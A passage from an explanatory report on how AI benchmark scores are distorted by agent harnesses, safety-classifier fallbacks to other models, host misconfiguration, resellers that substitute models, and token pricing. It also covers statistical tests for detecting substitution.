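where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is 63. This comes to about 9 points for OpenHands, so Claude's 8-point lead there could easily be luck. For PI it is also about 8 or 9 points, and luck is a poor explanation for a 30-point gap. The evidence that the harness changed the size of the gap is therefore much better than the evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

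Reversals are most likely between models of similar ability. In the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks in the four harnesses that ran it, so none of them would have put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness roughly preserves rankings even when it changes scores. Its explanation is that it's hard to build a harness good enough to lift a weak model past a much stronger one.

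### One harness for all models, or the best for each

Testers can use one common harness to compare models while keeping everything around them the same. The SWE-bench team does this on one of its leaderboards, running every model in mini-SWE-agent with little more than a command line. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) uses the same harness for all its models. A common harness makes scores easier to reproduce, and a vendor can't gain an advantage by tuning its software to the test. Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for most comparisons between models.

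But the same harness can suit one model better than another. CAIS runs every model in a simple harness called Terminus-2, where GPT-5 scored 25 points lower than in Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4% in the makers' own published scores. A common harness also leaves out the quality of the vendors' own software, as Willison points out, and customers may be paying for that software.

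A common harness can also go out of date. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environment and token limits it uses for *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores rose significantly, so it had to retest key models.

Testing each model with its best harness shows what a skilled user could get out of the model. OpenAI's playbook recommends this for measuring a model's capabilities, since a basic harness may lack something the model needs. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed its earlier work to save space. But the score then depends on how hard someone worked on the harness, and nobody can be sure that both models got equal attention.

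The maker's harness is also not always the best one. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, while Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them. In an earlier comparison, METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's own harnesses, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, which makes it easier to inspect, but a rival would have good reason to object because Codex is OpenAI's own product and the CAIS results show how much some GPT models can gain from it.

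*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. This costs more, but it would have caught the problem with Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench. A buyer who has already chosen a harness can just test both models in it.

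## Refusals, fallbacks and unannounced changes in a maker's own API

Customers who buy directly from the maker may still get an answer from a model they didn't ask for. A closed API is a service built around a model, and outsiders cannot inspect the model's weights or the servers it runs on. The service may include filters that block some requests and routing that sends others to a second or third model. A benchmark run through the API measures the filters, routing and models together.

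### What happened to a flagged prompt

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had more safeguards. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. The older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer a flagged prompt in Fable's place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at under 5% of sessions.

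When a request to Fable was flagged in Claude Code or Anthropic's other apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, according to the news article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus's work to Fable. The API refused flagged requests unless the tester had turned on an option to retry with Opus 4.8.

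Testers can easily mishandle an API refusal. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's API currently returns a refusal as a successful response with a reason code. A harness that resends only failed requests will not resend it, and may mark the empty reply wrong. Some prompts also cause refusals by accident. If a harness tells the model to write out its reasoning in a separate field, the API can refuse the request under a category for which Anthropic recommends no fallback.

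Once a flag triggers Anthropic's server-side fallback option, later requests in that conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An early flag in an agent's long programming task could therefore leave Opus to do most of the work. Each response now includes the name of the model that produced it, so testers who keep these records can count the steps the fallback model handled.

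LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 on biology tasks and found that, on several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 output tokens and run four commands.

### Three rules for scoring

Suppose the safeguards divert a share f of the tasks. The requested model gets a share a of the remaining tasks right, and the fallback model gets a share b of the diverted ones right. A tester can then report any of three scores:

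blended score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

strict score = (1 − f) × a

untouched score = a

The strict rule counts every diverted task as a failure, and the untouched rule leaves those tasks out. Testers used all three rules on Fable 5, but ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept ARC Prize's private questions.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, putting it first, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. This fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

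Fable 5 probably would have beaten Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without the fallback. Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus. If Opus got 46% of the diverted questions right, it added about 4 points to Fable's score, which is less than Fable's lead.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, published both a blended and a strict score. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it had turned on the fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA-Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% under the blended rule and 94th with 55.56% under the strict rule. Its overall Vals Index score was nearly the same under both, at 75.14% blended and 74.92% strict.

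The scores under the two rules differ by f × b, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 37.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. If Opus was right on 93% of the questions it received, the safeguards diverted about 40% of the full set. Fable was then right on about 93% of the rest, so it ranked 94th because it was often blocked from answering, even though it was good at science.

The overall score hardly moved because an index is a weighted average. If wᵢ is the weight of benchmark i, then

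drop in the index = w₁f₁b₁ + w₂f₂b₂ + … + wₙfₙbₙ

No benchmark score can rise under the strict rule, so nothing offsets the 37.6-point drop on GPQA-Diamond, the largest of any test. The index fell by only 0.22 points, so GPQA-Diamond can make up at most 0.6% of it. A law firm could reasonably ignore the refusals, but a biology lab that looked only at the index would be unprepared for them.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, kept untouched and diverted tasks apart. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone in Claude Code, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the diverted tasks, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over the whole test, Fable and its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the full set as on the untouched tasks, so the diverted tasks weren't noticeably harder for it. (The figures don't quite add up. With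 the reported 35% of tasks diverted, the blended score should be 21.0%, so the evaluators presumably counted or weighted some tasks differently.)

The choice of rule can matter even more than it did on GPQA-Diamond. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, or keeping online services running). The published percentages correspond to 60 successes, and Fable achieved 28 of them without help from a fallback model.

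| Rule | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Strict | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Untouched | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The 41.8% covers only the 67 tasks that the classifiers left untouched, and nobody knows whether those were easier than the rest, so comparing it with a rival's score on all 262 would be wrong. Agents' Last Exam avoided this problem by comparing every model on the same untouched tasks.

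On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 had a fallback rate of 100%. Its strict score is therefore zero, it has no untouched score, and its blended score comes entirely from Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi gives 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on this benchmark and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8.

### The maker's own table

Anthropic used different scoring rules for different benchmarks in one launch. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Fable 5.1, quotes the model's documentation as saying that it received zero on OSWorld and AutomationBench tasks where the safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the post says, Opus 4.8 finished such tasks and its successes counted. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the same fallback had occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

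Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That is slightly too confident, since the standard error of the difference would be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the gap is only 1.8 times that. Better evidence comes from a footnote in which Anthropic says that the two are the same model and that the gap comes from tasks on which "earlier, less precise" cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

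So neither score quite reflects what the public could buy at launch. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and it apparently tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards that it improved before launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for the release, states which of the two models each test used. Readers can't tell which model was tested if a later account shortens both names to "Claude 5.1".

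Safety scores have the same problem. In one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in coding tasks, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the result reported for Fable mostly reflects Opus.

### Is a blended score fair?

A rival maker could object that a blended score compares one model with two, because a substitute answered the questions Fable 5 refused, while rival models lost marks for any question they didn't answer themselves.

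The counterargument is that the test measures the service a customer buys. Taking this view, paddo calls the blended figure "the score of the model you are allowed". A score for the model without safeguards would describe something most customers can't get.

The objection is right that a ranking of models should not credit one model with another's answers. But the substitute was generally weaker than Fable, so it probably didn't make the underlying model look better than it was, though it did hide how much the safeguards reduced performance.

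The reply works well for Claude Code, where the fallback was automatic, but less well for the API, where customers had to turn it on. Customers who left it off were buying the service that scored 55.56% on GPQA-Diamond. To be even-handed, a tester could publish both scores, as Vals AI did, or send rivals' refusals to a second model too.

Artificial Analysis still uses the blended rule but now includes the fallback in the model's name. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the current model, released in November 2026, as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", with a score of 65, the highest of the 74 models compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one underlying model with different safeguards. "Default" means that Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the type of refusal and can change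 those choices later.

The label shows that a second model may have helped, but not how much. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models served about 4% of output tokens. The earlier 8% for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show that fallbacks halved. A short science question and a long programming job each count as one task but use very different numbers of tokens.

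### When the service changes but the name doesn't

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June because of US export controls and brought it back in July. Some users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside retest found that the weights were the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports a drop of about 10 points since June on another benchmark, Apex Sway. AInauten is a news digest and gives few details, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, buyers who relied on June's scores in July were using tests of a different service.

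Users could find out about those fallbacks, but at launch Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard against requests to help develop frontier AI models. According to launch documentation quoted by Willison, it would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, and recorded the change in a revised system card. None of the three scoring rules would have worked with the hidden version, because a tester would have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce. The effect on published scores was probably small, though, because most benchmarks don't include requests for help with building frontier models.

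Makers offer fixed version names so that customers can avoid unexpected updates. The name claude-sonnet-4-20250514, for example, refers to a version dated 14 May 2025. Some shorter names are aliases, which the maker can point to a newer version. Two testers who use the same alias a few months apart may therefore test different models.

*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese blog post, examines its writer's impression that Opus 4.8 sometimes got worse from mid-June 2026. The writer thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have replaced the weights under the same name, based on its documentation. But the software that serves the model can change without a new model name, and so can Claude Code's default effort setting, tools and fallback rules. One user's impression is poor evidence that quality fell, but the post is right to distinguish the model from the software and settings around it.

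In the best-documented case, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic published an account of them that September.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised this to 16% at the peak on 31 August. The second was a configuration error that sometimes made unsuitable tokens likely, so an English question could get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug could remove the most probable next token from consideration.

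Customers had not asked for a different model, and the model names stayed the same throughout. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account describes accidents, whereas some resellers deliberately substitute cheaper models. It also admitted that its own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

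A benchmark could miss such a fault. Suppose a misdirected request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. At 16%, it falls by 3.2 points, which is still hard to distinguish from chance in one run of 198 questions. Individual users could get much worse results than the average, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong servers.

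Repeating a test every day makes a lasting drop in scores easier to spot. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from an outside monitoring site, tracks coding, reasoning and tool use separately. It uses the Page-Hinkley statistic, which adds up departures from the usual score and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A small drop lasting weeks or a large one lasting a few days can set it off. But the alarm doesn't show whether a stricter filter or a faulty server caused the drop, and in 2025 Anthropic's engineers took weeks to untangle the causes of a decline even with full access to the system.

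## One model sold by many hosts

Popular open-weight models have many hosts. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 28 endpoints from 24 hosts for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the same mix of tokens, the most expensive endpoint charges 21 times as much as the cheapest. Most can handle a million tokens at once, but one is limited to 164,000. All 28 use the same model name, so a buyer could easily assume that GLM-5.3's benchmark scores apply to each of them.

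### How copies of the same model come to differ

One way for a host to save money is to store the weights less precisely.

memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 100 at 8 bits (a format called FP8) and 50 at 4 bits (FP4). Storing the weights at lower precision, called quantization, lets a host use fewer chips and often answer faster, but the rounding may make the answers worse.

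A host may also cap the length of each reply. A cap of 16,000 tokens is harmless for a customer-service bot but can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. A time limit on requests can do the same, especially on slow endpoints.

Hosts can also introduce errors in tool calls. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and arguments in a format its maker chose, and the host's software has to convert this into the format the customer's program expects. If the model writes the booking ID "00417" and the host passes on the number 417, the call can fail even though the model's output was correct. Hosts can also lose or override settings, so that a customer who asks for maximum effort gets less reasoning.

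### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (November 2026) measures how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. For each model, Artificial Analysis first runs its own copy as a reference, using the maker's official weights at the recommended precision and following the maker's instructions. It publishes the full configuration.

It then gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests. One has 500 tool-calling tasks, which each endpoint attempts three times. Another has 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with ten attempts at each. The last has 25 questions about long documents, with about 100,000 tokens of input per question and 25 attempts at each. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the endpoint's scores and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the reference's, then

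index = 100 × (e₁/r₁ + e₂/r₂ + e₃/r₃) / 3

An endpoint that matches the reference on every test gets an index of 100. Scores vary between runs, so Artificial Analysis gives each index a 95% confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the endpoint's runs and the reference's. The interval averages about 4.3 points either way. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole interval is under 100.

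| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |
| Total | 103 | 24 | |

Chance alone can't explain 24 low results. A 95% interval wrongly puts a perfect endpoint below the reference about 2.5% of the time, so you would expect two or three of 103 perfect endpoints to look bad. False alarms could cluster because all the endpoints for a model share one reference, and a lucky reference run would make them all look worse. But a lucky run would not produce an index of 67, and Artificial Analysis traced many of the low scores to specific faults.

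Output caps lowered scores the most. One GLM-5.3 endpoint cut replies off at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the Humanity's Last Exam questions, against 63.6% for the reference. Another, with a cap of 32,000 tokens, scored 24.8%. On a third endpoint, which scored 19.6%, most replies got stuck in repetitive reasoning until they hit the limit.

The index makes this look milder than it is. If the endpoint with the 16,384-token cap had matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would have been

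100 × (7.6/63.6 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 71

A customer who asks short questions might never notice the cap, while one with hard scientific problems would pay for a lot of unfinished reasoning. Artificial Analysis deliberately favours questions harder than most customers' work and uses the highest reasoning setting available, so its tests hit caps more often than everyday use would.

Two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash did not cut off any replies, but they produced about 30% fewer thinking tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. They scored about 48.5% on the exam questions, compared with 55.4% for the reference. Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned text values such as booking IDs as numbers, which lowered their scores on the tool-calling test by eight or nine points. Their scores on the other two tests were within two points of the reference.

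Endpoints with 4-bit weights mostly performed about as well as higher-precision references. All three FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash were in line with an 8-bit reference, with indexes from 97.2 to 104.2, and one FP4 endpoint for Muse Spark Open matched a 16-bit reference. Artificial Analysis reached the same conclusion for GLM-5.3. The intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of two or three percent, and a handful of endpoints is too few to judge every host's rounding. Still, output caps are probably a bigger concern for buyers than 4-bit weights.

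Caps and tool calls already stood out when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, so an unusually low bill can be a warning sign.

### Faults that nobody intended

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and found that scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and others enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the right reasoning effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at all three effort levels.

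Epoch AI's comparison partly measured availability. If a request still failed after three retries, the answer counted as wrong, so a host that turned away traffic at busy times lost points even if its copy of the model was perfect. Epoch AI doesn't normally count failed requests this way in the scores it publishes. However, it also left out hosts whose output limits were too low for the test, which made the remaining hosts look more alike.

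Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was fairly new, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to bugs that new models tend to arrive with and that developers fix over time. This is a problem for comparisons made in launch week, when interest is highest and the endpoints are least reliable.

Other companies' faults in hosting the Kimi models were making the models look bad, which gave their maker, Moonshot AI, a reason to investigate. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users of its K2 Thinking model kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many had used the wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, so Moonshot's API now enforces the right ones. But the company also found widespread differences between its API and those of other hosts.

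Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks on whether a host is running a Kimi model properly. The first confirms that the endpoint enforces the required settings. Two cover images, and two more cover tool calls and programming. The last is the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, included because long answers expose memory bugs and rounding damage that short ones don't. Moonshot's API averages 98.4% on the exam over 32 attempts per question, which gives hosts a target. Running all six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

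Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks. An earlier notice, Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), promoted its own API as much better at tool calls. Still, all the tests except the programming one are open source, so a host that disputes a result can rerun them. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers find them.

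vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows in detail how such faults arise. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and the article is an engineer's account of trying to get Kimi K2's tool calls to work on it. Over 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's first attempt made 218.

The problems came from how vLLM and Kimi's prompt software worked together, not from the model's weights. For security reasons, vLLM only passed on settings that a model's prompt software declared by name, and Kimi's had left one undeclared. Prompts therefore ended without the marker that signals the start of the model's reply, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a data structure that Kimi's prompt template wasn't written to handle, which put stray code into the prompt. It also discarded otherwise valid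 tool calls because their labels looked like "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

After Moonshot fixed the problems on its side, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's own API has a component that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent. So even a host that runs the official weights correctly may score below the maker's API, because the weights don't include components like this one.

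None of this required anyone to cut corners. And because many hosts use the same software, one repair can improve a lot of endpoints.

### Resellers that may serve another model

Some companies resell closed models that they can't run themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, first published in March 2026) audited what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts and don't disclose where they send the requests. They are popular in places where the models' makers don't sell access, including China. The definition excludes documented channels such as OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure.

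Zhang and colleagues began their search for shadow APIs with papers from two 2024 research conferences. They found 92 projects whose public code used a language model API, and 21 of those called a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, which turned up more papers and more addresses, until they had 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

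Between September and December 2025, they then tested three of the services in depth, using eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. The worst result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to find out which models were answering. It sends a set of queries, turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest match among known models. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the model the customer had ordered.

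| Model ordered | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

Random error explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm across 24 endpoints. But some of the matches are doubtful. On four endpoints, LLMmap matched a larger or newer model than the one ordered, and it's not obvious why a reseller would send GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5-mini.

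The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025. This is even more surprising because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 3% on that exam when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Perhaps the resellers sent different requests to different models, or LLMmap may have picked the closest match for a model it couldn't identify. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

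Cases are more convincing when the fingerprint and the accuracy agree. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner had a fingerprint that matched DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, and it scored 39 points below the official API on AIME 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, matched the right model at all three resellers but still scored very poorly on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Replies that stopped before the answer, like those Epoch AI saw, might also explain the poor results. All three resellers had almost the same low score, which suggests a common cause.

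The 45.8% covers three popular services out of 17, so it is not an estimate for the whole market. Zhang and colleagues also found no link between a reseller's prices and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that price is no guide to quality. But they had only 24 endpoints, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

### Checks on memory and billing

A reseller can also shortchange customers while using the right model. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) present a set of checks called GateScope. They used it to test ten gateways, which are services that offer several makers' models through one API. The paper refers to the gateways by code names.

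Researchers trained a program to recognise each model by features such as the length and structure of its reasoning. It attributed 97% of the replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint to GPT-5, but only 13% of those from the worst gateway. The gateway didn't necessarily substitute another model for the other 87%, because changed settings could also shift these features.

GateScope tests for silent truncation, where a gateway drops part of a long conversation to save tokens. The tester gives the model an identity and a preference, changes the subject, updates the preference, changes the subject again and finally asks for both. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o answered the final question correctly in all five conversations. Through one gateway, it did so in only one or two of the five. The test couldn't reveal truncation with GPT-4o-mini, which usually failed even through OpenAI's API.

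Lin and colleagues calculated what each gateway should have charged for GPT-4o, counting cached input at its discounted price where a gateway offered one. Eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount. One overcharged by 7.6%, and another overcharged by 62.8%, billing $11.09 instead of $6.81.

The calculation uses each gateway's own prices and reported token counts, so a gap of zero doesn't mean the price is fair. One gateway with no gap charged $10.14 for work that cost $2.27 at OpenAI. Another reported about 365,000 output tokens where OpenAI reported 201,000, and its bill also had no gap. The extra tokens may have been real, but the calculation would not have shown it if the gateway had made them up.

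### How to test which model is answering

Suspicions about hidden model substitution go back at least to September 2024, when HyperWrite, a start-up that makes writing tools, announced Reflection 70B as the best open-weight model. The published weights did much worse in outside tests than HyperWrite had claimed. A private API did better, but users who questioned it got replies suggesting that it was really Anthropic's Claude. Reflection's developers denied this, and outsiders had no reliable way to check.

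Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it, because a host can add a hidden instruction to give a different name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually gave that name. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent the same 100 queries to several hosts and to their own copy of the model, and the outputs never matched exactly.

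A better approach is to compare how often different answers come up. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick an item, such as a number or a colour, from a short list. Models pick some answers more often than others, and these answers differ between models. The tester puts each of five questions to a trusted endpoint 1,000 times, then to the suspect endpoint 50 times.

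Suppose that on one question the trusted endpoint picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and 3 in the other 400, while the suspect picks 7 in 20 of its 50 replies. The tester compares these counts with the ones expected if both endpoints had the same habits:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Here χ² is about 7.9, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005).

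With five questions there are five chances of a false alarm. If the tester flagged an endpoint whenever any one question had p below 0.05, an honest endpoint would fail about 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time. Miao and colleagues therefore combine the five results into one:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − pᵢ))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

A very small p produces a very large T, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four questions in the example each have p = 0.5, they add nothing, and the combined p is about 0.025. The test flags the endpoint because this is below 0.05.

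### What these tests can catch

Miao and colleagues tried every possible swap among 16 models, 240 in all, and repeated each audit 1,000 times. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. It could also tell apart models from the same family. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most $0.96 to build a reusable reference.

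But the test detects different behaviour, which doesn't necessarily mean a different model. Miao and colleagues also tested the right model with changed settings. Under moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase or JSON answers, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, often triggered it for some models. A reseller that adds a harmless instruction to every request could therefore fail. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the difference in behaviour is real.

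Cai and colleagues were much more pessimistic about tests based on text alone, partly because they studied a harder problem, distinguishing full-precision models from quantized copies of the same models. Text classifiers did no better than chance. They also tried model equality testing, which measures how similar two sets of replies are, then shuffles replies between the sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. For smaller models, it detected the quantized copy less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but a host could defeat it by using the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests.

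These results are compatible because the newer study tested 16 different models, none of which was a quantized copy of another. Failing to detect a quantized copy may also matter less to the buyer. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Smaller models sometimes lost more, though, and a buyer served a quantized copy still hasn't received the full precision they paid for.

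A reseller that mixes replies from the real model and a substitute is a problem for any test that assumes one model gives all the answers. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of substituted replies. With an even mix and 50 replies per question, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points. That figure comes from simulated mixtures of stored replies, not from tests of live resellers. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

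Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text, because even quantization changes them. But many hosts don't provide these probabilities, and the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out closed models. Cai and colleagues think secure hardware is the most robust option. It runs the model in a sealed part of the chip and can prove to the customer which weights and software it used. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. The host has to agree to offer the proof, and the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host.

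## Price per token and the cost of a correct answer

Even buyers who know exactly which model is answering can't read the cost of a job off a price list. A job may take one request or fifty, and each request can contain three kinds of token at three prices:

cost of a request = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Cached input is text the vendor has kept from an earlier request. The cost of a job is the total for all its requests, including failed ones that the vendor still charges for.

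An agent's total cost can be surprising because it usually resends the whole record of its work with every request. Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. It makes 20 requests, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half from the model and half from its tools. The agent sends a total of 580,000 input tokens and receives 20,000 output tokens. Without caching, the input costs $2.32 and the output costs $0.40.

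Caching cuts the total from $2.72 to about 75 cents. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the input price to reread it. The agent stores 48,000 tokens for 24 cents and rereads 532,000 for 11 cents. The output still costs 40 cents, so its share of the bill rises from 15% to more than half.

This may be why two accounts of agents' spending seem to disagree. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, summarises a study that attributed the high cost of coding agents to input tokens. But when Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending. In those runs, 96.3% of the input came from the cache. Smékal warns that the split depends on the price list and the cache, so it doesn't carry over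 to other models.

A comparison that gives only input and output prices can therefore leave out the price of cached input, which can make up most of an agent's tokens. That price also varies between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists cached input at a tenth of the normal input price. Anthropic charges the same fraction on most of its models, but a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

### A token is not a fixed amount of text

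Claude Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but used a new tokenizer. Anthropic said the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content.

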